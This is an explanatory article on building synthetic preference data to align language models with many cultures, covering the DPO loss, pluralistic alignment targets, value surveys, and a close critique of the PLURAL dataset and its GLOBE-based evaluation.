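# Synthetic preference data for aligning language models with many cultures

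## Preference data and why cultures complicate it

A large language model learns to predict which words come next by training on a large body of text. It can then answer most questions in many ways, some useful and some not, and developers narrow the range by training it on pairs of answers with the better one marked. A prompt with one preferred and one dispreferred response is a *preference pair* (some papers call the three texts a triplet). Paid workers have usually marked the better answers, and a disproportionate share of them came from Western, English-speaking countries. Researchers who want models to serve everyone else have therefore turned to *synthetic preference data*, in which a language model, the *generator*, writes the prompts or responses, or chooses between the responses.

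Two people on different continents will mostly agree on which of two answers contains an arithmetic mistake, but they may disagree on which gives better advice about a sick parent without either being wrong. The standard training methods were designed for disagreements like those over arithmetic, where one person is wrong.

### From comparisons to a loss function

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score responses in a way that predicts those choices. They then train the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the language model without a reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025)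 credits their method, DPO, with simpler implementation and more stable training.

The derivation starts from an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

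A gap of zero gives even odds and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words: take the original probabilities and tilt them towards responses with high reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round, so that the reward appears in terms of the model's own probabilities, $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put that into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses and cancels when one subtracts one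 score from the other. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
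- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response $y$ after the prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a fixed copy from before the training.
- $h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log ratio of the two, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less so.
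- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function above, and the logarithms are natural ones.

Suppose a woman with a job in the city writes that her widowed father can no longer manage alone, and asks whether she should move back. The preferred response advises her to go home, and the dispreferred one advises her to keep the job and pay for a carer. Whole paragraphs have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with their logarithms. Using invented figures, suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −120 to the preferred response and −110 to the dispreferred one, which makes the advice to pay for a carer much more probable under that model.

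When training begins, the model and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss on this pair is about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. Later, the values are −115 and −125. The log ratios are now +5 and −15, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. The loss has dropped to about 0.13. The pair also has less influence, because its gradient is weighted by $\sigma$ of the bracket with its sign reversed, which has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.12. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore hardly change it. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the log ratios, so it would be exactly the same if the two values had ended at −122 and −132, even though both responses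 would then be less likely than at the start.

The formula does not include the person who made the choice. It gives each response one hidden score, as if everyone shared it. If a second person reverses the pair about the father, the two copies of the pair pull the same parameters in opposite directions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe such methods as fitting the "average" human preference and treating the variation between people as noise.

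Synthetic data create a smaller mismatch. Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model produce the two responses that people compare, whereas in a synthetic dataset another model has often written both.

### Three kinds of pluralism

If the average is the wrong target, a developer could use one of the three that Sorensen and colleagues define. These lead to quite different answers to questions such as whether an adult child should move back to care for a parent.

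*Overton pluralism* asks for one answer that sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political scientist's term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply would explain, without picking a side, that many people regard moving back as a duty no career outweighs, that others think money, regular visits or a rota among siblings can fulfil the duty, and that others believe a parent has no claim on a grown child's working life. Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population, grouping the answers and setting a minimum level of support. They also recognise the risk of false balance, where a fringe view gets the same space as a common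 one. A view that easily meets the threshold in one country may miss it in another, so someone has to decide which population sets the window.

A model has *steerable pluralism* if it can be made to answer from a stated perspective. Given a question $x$ and an attribute $a$, its response must faithfully reflect $a$. If the model is told that the user puts family obligation first, it advises her to move back and helps her plan it; if it is told that she puts her independence first, it helps her find a carer. This works well when $a$ is a principle, but when $a$ is a country, people within it still disagree. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes risk stereotyping people or "flattening" their views. Flattening, the loss of differences between or within cultures, can happen both when a generator writes the data and when a model trains on them.

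Under *distributional pluralism*, a model's answers, sampled many times, should match the spread of views in a population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the humans and $g$ the group they belong to. If 50% of a country's adults say the child should move back, 30% say the siblings should share the work and 20% say she should stay where she is, then a thousand runs of the model should produce these answers roughly 500, 300 and 200 times. This is useful for simulating a population or piloting a questionnaire, but it is an odd way to advise the woman herself, who asks once and gets one answer drawn at random. The model will also give harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer adds some limit on what counts as reasonable.

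Wu and Bodhwani add that none of these targets is complete until one specifies whose preferences count. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that reverses these percentages still matches the combined population exactly, at 50%. A dataset that pools many countries is open to the same error.

Researchers have not studied the three kinds of pluralism equally. Of the 29 works that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both objective and population, several tried to steer models by country or to match a country's distribution of answers. They found none that tested Overton pluralism against a particular country's views.

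### Culture as knowledge and culture as values

"Culture" includes both knowledge and values, and training data can contain one without the other. Knowledge includes which dishes belong to a festival, how to address a mother-in-law, and when to take off one's shoes. Values are what people think someone ought to do. Most questions about festivals and etiquette have a correct answer, which Sorensen and colleagues define as one that somebody can verify conclusively or that an overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. The question about the father has reasonable answers but no correct one. It is a *contested question*, on which people divide because their values differ, within a country or between countries.

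A model could know enough about ancestor worship to pass a quiz on its rites and still advise everyone to put their own career first. Some indirect evidence suggests that this gap between cultural knowledge and values is real. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which regional models built for local languages were "fluent but foreign", meaning that they learned the language but kept American values. Fluency is different from knowledge of customs, but it is another local skill that the models learned without local values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) attributes the narrow range of models' answers to default behaviour rather than ignorance of other values. Neither finding directly tests how training on cultural facts affects a model's values. Until someone tests this, it seems unwise to assume that teaching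 a model facts about a culture will also teach it that culture's values.

Agarwal and colleagues use a finer distinction from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. *Prescriptive* beliefs concern what people ought to do, such as whether to put family before leisure. *Descriptive* beliefs are perceptions of the world, such as whether elections are fair. *Primitive* beliefs, their third category, concern personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services. They keep only the prescriptive beliefs for training. Knowing that a respondent goes to the mosque every Friday does not settle what an assistant should recommend when her work and family conflict.

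### What the value surveys offer

The best-established record of prescriptive beliefs comes from *value surveys*, cross-national questionnaires that social scientists have repeated for decades. The main ones are the World Values Survey (WVS) and the European Values Study (EVS). For their most recent round, the two programmes agreed on a common core of questions and released the results together. The joint file holds responses from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, the page where the German archive GESIS distributes it. It covers more countries than the WVS alone but has fewer variables, 231 compared with 613.

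The name Integrated Values Survey (IVS) refers to two different datasets. World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* uses it only for the full time series, which covers 452 surveys from 115 countries and territories over about forty years. Agarwal and colleagues use it for the 2017–2022 joint release.

These surveys are attractive as a source because they aim to represent each country's adults, whereas a crowdwork platform reaches only the people who have signed up to it. The rules for an earlier WVS wave, reproduced in the IHSN survey catalogue, require at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries. The sample must represent all residents aged 18 and over in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. The European Values Study's *Methods and sample* describes a similar design for its 2008 round, in which interviewers approached a representative random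 sample of adults in each country face to face.

Survey practice varies more than the rules suggest. In South Korea, Gallup aimed for 1,200 adults, worked from the register of residents, divided the country into eight regions and left out Jeju Island because less than 1% of the population lives there, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*. The association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zealand* reports that researchers there drew names from the electoral roll and posted the questionnaire, with up to four mailings to each person. A sample of 1,200 is enough to describe a nation but gives little information about smaller groups, since a minority that makes up 1% of the population would supply about a dozen respondents.

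DPO cannot train directly on survey answers. Its loss function needs a prompt like one a user would write and two complete responses whose probabilities the model can compute, and a questionnaire supplies neither. Suppose a respondent reads that adult children have a duty to care for their parents and ticks 2, "agree", on a five-point scale. One could use the survey item as the prompt and mark "2" as preferred over "4", but that would train the model to produce a digit after a survey question and might not change its advice to someone with an ageing parent. The answer also omits the respondent's reasons, which might be religion, gratitude or the price of nursing homes, and each would call for a different reply. Someone therefore has to invent the situation, the wording and the arguments on both sides, and a language model does this at the scale that training requires.

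### The shortage of human preferences

One alternative is to ask more people in more places. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues made the most ambitious early attempt in late 2023, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific, asked about their backgrounds and values, and had them talk to 21 language models about anything they liked, something that mattered to them, or something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

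PRISM was a large step forward from the early, widely used feedback studies that Kirk and colleagues compared it with. In the study by Bai and colleagues (2022), 28 people, all living in the United States, contributed more than 80% of the feedback. In another, every participant lived in Britain.

The results also depended on who was asked. The models in the study are long out of date, but the pattern among the raters is still of interest. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Even on near-identical prompts, such as whether God exists, people still disagreed about which answer was best. In a simulation with the American sample, when only men chose the model, everyone else tended to get one they rated lower. The most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when people saw it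 next to three others, so no single model would have pleased a majority.

PRISM's headline figure of 75 countries needs some care. It counts countries of birth, and the participants lived in only 38. People born in the United States and the United Kingdom make up 42% of the sample; by residence the share is 48%. Part of this was deliberate, because Prolific could provide samples matched to the census only for those two countries. But the rest of the world is very thinly spread:

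| | Born there | Living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 |
| South Africa | 91 | 86 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 0 |
| China | 4 | 0 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0 |

More than twenty countries in the sample have only one participant each. About 65% of the sample is white, 31 people are Muslim, and almost all of the text is in English. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample "still skews White, Western and educated".

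Money is probably only part of the explanation, and finding participants looks like the harder problem. Participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for all 1,500, before platform fees and the researchers' time. Outside the United States and Britain, Kirk and colleagues could set up studies only in the 33 countries where Prolific had more than one eligible worker. More than two years later, Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their models but had to give up because the platform still had too few workers there.

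### What a generator brings with it

Agarwal and colleagues avoided recruiting anyone by having language models turn existing survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. They say the same procedure would work for all 92 countries in the joint file. The survey respondents were also far better sampled than a crowdwork platform's can be. Kirk and colleagues had anticipated that simulated people would be tempting because human research involves "expense and inconvenience", its ethics approval, interface design and annotation are slow, and new models appear every few months.

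However, the generator's own values can affect the data it produces. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 models' answers to everyday prompts in English almost entirely favoured secular values and individual self-expression. A generator with that tendency, asked for a reasonable answer about the father, may well argue for the paid carer with more warmth and better arguments than for going home, whichever answer it has to label as preferred. Models can also introduce smaller assumptions. When Kirk and colleagues tried using GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' own descriptions of their ethnic backgrounds, it returned "white" where someone had written "american", so they sorted the descriptions by hand.

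Much therefore depends on the *seed*, the item the generator starts from. The seed may be only a country's name, in which case the generator supplies everything about that country's values. It may also be a real person's survey answers, which determine which side of the question the preferred response should take. Using survey answers is a form of *grounding*, which means tying the generated data to evidence from outside the generator. The generator still supplies the scenario, the wording and the reasons on both sides.

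## Turning survey answers into preference pairs

Some researchers who start from value surveys use one answer per country. In PLURAL, a dataset that Agarwal and colleagues at Cornell University released in July 2026, each pair is instead based on one person's answers to a few related questions. It is less clear how much of each finished pair comes from that person.

### Choosing the questions and the people

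Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey's items into 59 question groups, so that the generator would see a person's answers to related items together. Two of them then labelled each group independently as prescriptive, descriptive or primitive, following Rokeach's distinction. They agreed on 79.7% of the groups, or 47 of the 59. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

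$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both coders had assigned the same proportions of labels at random. Kappa was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. By convention that is substantial agreement, but the two coders still put a dozen groups in different categories while using the same written definitions.

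The selection kept most of the doubtful groups. Thirty-five groups qualified because at least one coder had called them prescriptive, and a second review of the rest added six. The final 41 therefore probably include some items that only loosely concern what people ought to do.

The researchers then drew 100 respondents from each country. They looked for the demographic variables that best explained differences in people's answers, and settled on sex, four age bands and three levels of education, which together make 24 cells. The 100 people fill those cells in roughly the same proportions as the country's adults do. To find out whether 100 was enough, the researchers simulated 10,000 samples at each of a range of sizes and measured how far each sample was from the country:

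$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{24} |p_i - q_i|$$

This is the total variation distance, where $p_i$ is the share of the sample in cell $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the country's population in that cell, estimated with the survey's own weights. A value of 0.05 means that five in every hundred people in the sample would have to change cells to match the population exactly. The researchers wanted 99% of samples to have a distance below 0.05, and samples of 50 to 100 people were enough in all 92 countries.

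That makes the sample a good match on sex, age and education, but people who share all three can still disagree about almost anything. In a simple random sample of 100 people, the share who agree with a statement can easily differ from the country's true figure by ten percentage points, and matching the demographics probably reduces this error only a little.

The researchers also used five of the 20 countries (Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe) for testing. They picked the other 15 by repeatedly drawing from the least represented group on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a political science chart that groups countries by their values.

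### One respondent, two stages

One Brazilian respondent is a woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. A pair made from her answers concerns a strike. Interviewers for the value surveys ask people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one or would never do so, and she presumably gave the last answer.

In the first stage, the generator receives the respondent's demographic details, one group of survey questions and her answers to them. It is instructed to write a first-person question with specific circumstances that she might ask an AI, a preferred answer that follows from her survey response, and a dispreferred answer that contradicts it. The generator should use the demographic details, avoid restating the survey item, and take sides. Each answer must make a strong argument from values, usually by recommending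 an action. The generator writes five such triplets for each group, all in English and each with a different scenario.

The invented scenario for this pair is about a factory worker whose colleagues are planning an unofficial strike over safety. She is afraid of losing her job, but the factory has had two accidents in a month. The preferred answer is to stay out of the strike, and the dispreferred answer is to join it.

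The answers so far are terse positions. In the second stage, a model is given the question and one position, and told to maintain that position and argue for it convincingly. The template for this stage leaves out the woman's demographics and survey answer, and doesn't indicate which position she preferred. That seems sensible, since a model told which answer would be rejected might argue for it badly, but it doesn't remove the model's own leanings.

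After expansion, the preferred answer is several paragraphs long. It explains that unofficial strikes lack legal protection and that the woman could lose the income her family depends on, and it recommends reporting the accidents to the personnel department or a government safety agency instead. The dispreferred answer argues that management cannot fire everyone and that, without a strike, another accident will eventually happen.

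Only the refusal to join the strike comes from the respondent's survey answer. The generator made up the factory, the accidents and the reason. She might refuse to join an unofficial strike because she distrusts the organisers, or because she thinks workers should go through their union, but the pair would still train a model to put job security first. Nobody asked her whether she would still refuse after two accidents in a month. The survey item also fits poorly in a dataset of prescriptive beliefs, because a person who would never strike may not object to others doing so.

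The preferred answer also refers to "the position you've shared", although the woman in the scenario has not shared one. The phrase probably comes from the expansion template. Both answers in every pair go through the same template, so such stray wording should not systematically favour one side.

Another pair gives some reason to think that the survey answers steer the generator. An Indian farmer over 60, with less than primary education, asks whether to give up rice for crops that need less water, as the government wants during a drought. In PLURAL, the preferred answer advises him to switch, and the dispreferred one defends continuing to grow rice as his family has for generations. A generator given only his demographics might well have had him prefer tradition.

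Neither pair mentions its country. Instead, the researchers trained a separate version of the model for each country they tested, using only that country's pairs.

### How large the dataset is

This procedure yields 41 × 5 = 205 pairs per respondent, 20,500 per country, and 410,000 across 20 countries. Agarwal and colleagues report a total of about 500,000, but 410,000 should if anything be an upper limit, because some respondents skip questions.

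The training files also fit the smaller number better. They contain between 17,400 and 18,884 pairs for each of the five test countries, after the researchers set aside 5% for validation and removed pairs with very long prompts. Setting aside 5% of 20,500 pairs would leave 19,475, which is close to those counts. A total of 500,000 would mean 25,000 pairs per country, so the length limit would have had to remove more than a fifth of the remaining pairs. That seems unlikely, because the published prompts are only a few sentences long. The release may contain more than one version of some pairs, since several models wrote the expansions, but this is a guess.

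Each respondent requires 41 calls to the generator in the first stage and another 410 in the second, which expands both answers in each of 205 pairs. Because this takes so much computation, the researchers used only 100 people per country, although nearly every national survey had at least 1,000.

### What survives the rewriting

If the generator had replaced people's answers with those of a generic reasonable person, respondents from different countries would look much the same in the finished data. To test this, the researchers tried to predict respondents' countries, using the 500 people from the five test countries.

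A simple classifier predicted each person's country, once from the raw survey answers and once from the synthetic pairs. For the survey, its input was the person's answers coded as a list of 111 numbers. For the pairs, an embedding model converted each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The classifier's input was the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the dispreferred one, averaged over the person's pairs. On people it had not seen in training, the classifier was right 89.4% of the time with the survey answers and 78.0% with the synthetic pairs. Guessing would give 20%.

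So most of the information that separates the five countries remains, but it is harder to tell how much of it concerns values. The subtraction is meant to remove local details that appear in both answers, such as the name of a city, but it cannot remove a detail that appears in only one. If the preferred answers for Japanese respondents often mention *oyakoko*, the duty to care for one's parents, the classifier may detect the word rather than the value it expresses.

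A second test concerned differences within a country. The researchers measured the distance between every two respondents from the same country, in the survey and again in the synthetic data, and compared the two distributions. The mismatch was only about 5% of the average distance between respondents. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey codes and embeddings have no common unit of distance, so the researchers first divided each set of distances by its own average. The test can therefore detect a generator that squeezes Japanese respondents together while leaving Brazilians spread out, but it would miss one that halved every difference between people. It also compares only the overall pattern of distances, so two people with similar views in the survey could end up far apart in the synthetic data without affecting the result.

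A generator can also become repetitive and give every elderly Japanese man who values family the same dilemma. To check for this, the researchers grouped respondents with similar demographics and values and made 150,070 comparisons between the questions written for them. Only 3.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.75, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Two questions from Zimbabwe, right at that threshold, both asked whether to fight for the country in a war. One speaker has elderly parents and a farm to look after, and the other is a mother of two and her family's only earner. The situations differ, but a model trained on both questions would learn much the same thing from them.

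The researchers also read 50 random triplets, ten from each test country. They judged that 49 (98%) followed the respondent's survey answers and that 39 (78%) mentioned explicit demographic details. Some contained convincing local detail, such as Brazilian job-search sites and a reference to Rabindranath Tagore. But they also found a Malaysian scenario full of Western names and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The sample was small, and the researchers were judging a dataset they had built themselves.

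### GLOBE and the benchmark built on it

To test whether training on the pairs changes a model's values, the researchers needed a measure from outside the survey, and they used one derived from GLOBE, the Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness programme. The management scholar Robert House founded GLOBE in 1991. Its researchers developed nine dimensions of culture and scored each society on them, as GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study* explains. The data came from 17,300 middle managers in 951 organisations, all in food processing, financial services or telecommunications, according to GLOBE's *About the Study*.

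Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-GLOBE*, turned the nine dimensions into a test for language models. Their comparison figures for the United States and China give an idea of the scale, which runs from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | A high score means that people favour | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance orientation | rewarding improvement and excellence | 6.14 | 5.67 |
| Power distance | concentrating power at higher levels | 2.85 | 3.10 |
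| Institutional collectivism | sharing resources and acting collectively | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| In-group collectivism | pride in and loyalty to family or organisation | 5.77 | 5.09 |
| Gender egalitarianism | smaller differences between gender roles | 5.06 | 3.68 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | relying on rules and procedures | 4.00 | 5.28 |
| Assertiveness | being tough and dominant with others | 4.32 | 5.44 |
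| Future orientation | planning and delaying gratification | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Humane orientation | fairness, generosity and kindness | 5.53 | 5.32 |

The American managers score higher than the Chinese on in-group collectivism, which may seem surprising. Part of the explanation may be that GLOBE produced two scores for every dimension, one for how a society is and one for how its managers thought it should be. The scores in the table look like the second set because both countries score low on power distance, which GLOBE describes as universally undesirable. Agarwal and colleagues do not say which set they used. If they followed Karinshak and colleagues, the target for their models is what managers in three industries in the 1990s wanted their societies to become. GLOBE 2020, a newer phase of the research, is examining how far those cultures have changed since. The survey answers behind PLURAL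 date from 2017 to 2022 and come from the general population, so some mismatch between the training data and the target is inevitable.

Karinshak and colleagues first had models rate GLOBE's original statements with a number, and the ratings reflected how each model used the scale more than its values. GLM-4, a Chinese model, averaged between 5.1 and 6.5 on every dimension, while GPT-3.5 stayed between 2.3 and 3.1. These patterns disappeared when the models answered open questions, such as whether a manager should base bonuses on merit or pay everyone in the same role equally. The benchmark contains 900 open questions, 100 for each dimension. People wrote ten of each 100, and GPT-4 wrote the other 90 following the same pattern.

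Each free-form answer then needs a score from 1 to 7. Karinshak and colleagues had four language models score the answers, using a description of high and low scores, and combined the results with a formula fitted to human ratings of 144 answers. On 72 further answers, the combined score differed from the human ratings by 0.64 points on average. The formula gave nearly all the weight to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and almost none to the two Chinese models.

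Agarwal and colleagues used the same questions and scoring instructions but a single LLM judge, GPT-5 Mini. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models on 500 answers. The team did not compare its scores with human ones, reasoning that Karinshak and colleagues had already validated the instructions, but that earlier validation was of a weighted panel of older models. Three recent models may well give similar scores and still make the same mistake about, say, what counts as assertive in Japan.

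### The effect of training

The base model for the main tests was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta that was already two years old and is small by current standards. For each test country, the researchers used DPO to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model unchanged, for one pass through the data with $\beta = 0.1$. Each model then answered the 900 questions once. The error for model $m$ and country $c$ is the average gap between the two profiles:

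$$\text{MAE}_{m,c} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat{\mu}_{m,d} - \mu^*_{c,d}\right|$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_{m,d}$ is the model's mean score over the 100 questions for dimension $d$, and $\mu^*_{c,d}$ is the country's GLOBE score. The target is a single average per dimension, so this tests whether a model can move towards a country's mean, not whether it can reproduce the spread of opinion there.

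Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), and every reduction was statistically significant. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%. In another comparison, the prompt included the country's nine GLOBE scores, the same scores used to measure the error, yet the model often did no better than with no information at all. Having a country's profile in the prompt evidently did not enable this model to give advice that fitted it.

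Averaged over the five countries, the error fell on seven of the nine dimensions, rose on humane orientation and barely changed on gender egalitarianism. The training did not visibly harm the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the Brazilian version scored 63.7% and the original model 63.2%.

The researchers also trained models on Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected from people in five countries. Of the five countries in the test, it covers only India and Brazil. Training on Community Alignment brought a moderate gain in India and none in Brazil, even though it supplied more training examples than PLURAL in both countries (53,988 against 18,096 in India). One possible reason is that PLURAL's answers take sides by design and the test asks for a decision with a short explanation, so training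 on PLURAL also prepares a model for the test's format.

The untrained model's error for India was 1.30 points, and the full PLURAL training reduced it to 0.94. Measured the same way, the five test countries' real profiles are 0.49 points apart on average, so the model trained to resemble India is further from India than these countries typically are from one another. This also means that much of the original error was common to all five countries, and training could reduce that part without teaching the model anything particularly Indian. The adapted models are indeed much closer to one another than the countries are. Scoring the model trained for India against Japan's profile would show how much of the improvement is specific to India.

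When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other base models, they chose Brazil because it lies further than India from the global average, and a model cannot get closer to Brazil just by becoming more average. The gains were 6.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 6.0% for the 14-billion-parameter version. Both beat the alternatives but were well below the gains with Llama. The researchers had not adjusted the training settings for the new models, so better results may be possible.

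### Real answers or invented people

A second figure for India, 18.1%, comes from an experiment that tested whether the personas need to be grounded in survey responses, or whether any varied collection of Indian characters would work as well. The researchers took the roughly 1,300 personas containing the string "india" from PersonaHub, a large collection of short descriptions of invented people, and put them through the same two stages. This gave about 5,500 pairs, far fewer than PLURAL has for India. To make the comparison fair, they trained one model on 5,000 PersonaHub pairs and another on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from PLURAL's Indian data.

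| Training data for India | Average error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| PLURAL, all Indian pairs | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The fair comparison is between 18.1% and PersonaHub's 7.0%, because both models were trained on the same amount of data. Training on the full set raises the figure from 18.1% to 27.7%.

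Real answers probably explain part of the gap, but the two sets of seeds also differ in subject. Every PLURAL pair begins with a survey question about family, work, authority or another subject on which values differ, and GLOBE covers many of the same subjects. A persona might be a software tester who likes cricket, and the dilemma a generator invents for him may have little to do with hierarchy or risk. The search string is also crude, since it would also match a schoolteacher from Indiana. A cleaner test would keep the survey questions and the respondents' demographics but have the generator guess the answers. If that did nearly as well as PLURAL, most of the benefit would come from the choice of questions.

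### What the human evaluators saw

The researchers also recruited 176 people through Prolific: 75 in Brazil, 68 in India and 33 in Japan. Each person read ten scenarios with two answers, one from the PLURAL model for their country and one from a comparison model, in random order and without knowing which was which. In one scenario, a good position opens up at work, and the two answers are to apply and prepare to compete with several colleagues, or to hold back for the sake of the relationships. Participants chose the answer that was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They separately chose the one closer to their own values, but the researchers analysed only the judgements about the country.

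The analysis accounted for repeated judgments by the same person and of the same scenario. Evaluators chose the PLURAL answer over the untrained model's answer with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, or 0.66 overall. The Brazilian result did not differ significantly from chance. Against the model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only the Indian result was significant.

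The evaluators saw only 36 of the benchmark's 900 questions, which the researchers chose because the models' scores differed most on them. This was sensible, since asking people which answer is more Japanese wastes their time if both models recommend merit-based bonuses. But it means that 0.66 is the probability that people notice and approve of the difference when the LLM judge has already scored the two answers far apart. Across all 900 questions, the two models' answers would often be nearly alike and the preference would presumably be much closer to even, so the figure does not describe how often a user in Mumbai would find the trained model more Indian in ordinary use.

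The sample was also unbalanced, since about three quarters of the evaluators were men and more than half were under 30, although the Japanese group was older. Asking evaluators about their country's values rather than their own reduces the effect of this imbalance, because a young man can report values he does not share, but it also invites stereotypes. One Japanese evaluator said that society as a whole values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. An answer could win a comparison by matching a well-known stereotype of Japan that fits fewer and fewer people there.

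Some of the evaluators' comments were about customs rather than values. For a scenario about a family reunion, the comparison model proposed a fixed date every year, while the PLURAL model proposed a WhatsApp group, which one evaluator called "quintessentially Indian". That description is fair, but a model could be trained to suggest the app Indian families use without any change in the values it expresses about family obligations.

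### Country averages and cultural narratives

Two years before PLURAL, *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) used survey answers much more directly. It took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and gave each culture one answer to each question. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the English-speaking answer was "disagree" and the Arabic one was "strongly agree". The paper defined cultures by language and covered nine of them. Where several countries share a language, it averaged answers from representative countries, so Jordan and Iraq stood for the Arab world, and Mexico and Argentina for Spanish speakers.

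Fifty examples are too few to train on, so Li and colleagues generated more questions from them. GPT-4 rewrote each question, and a filter kept five versions whose embeddings were similar enough to the original's. GPT-4 then suggested synonyms for some of the words, which produced two variants of each version. This gave 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new questions for each culture, each paired with the original question's answer.

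Keeping the answer fixed prevents the generator from substituting its own opinions, but it works only if the rewritten question still means the same thing. In one published example, the goal of making one's parents proud was rewritten as bringing "vanity" to them, which hardly anyone would endorse, yet it passed the filter. Li and colleagues had 50 people check the rewritten questions, and on the whole these people judged them equivalent to the originals.

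The resulting models learned by imitating example answers, without dispreferred answers to compare them with. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 this way cost about $6 per model. The fine-tuned models beat the original by 8.1% on average and roughly matched GPT-4, a striking result for the price at the time. However, almost all of the 60 tests measured how well the models detected things like hate speech, offensive language or spam. No test measured whether, for example, the Arabic model gave better advice to a woman in Amman.

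Averaging survey answers can hide disagreement within a country, a problem PLURAL avoids in its data. If half a country strongly agrees with a statement and the other half strongly disagrees, the average is a neutral answer that nobody gave. PLURAL would contain some pairs that prefer agreement and others that prefer disagreement, each based on a respondent's answer. However, the GLOBE test still scores the trained model against a national average.

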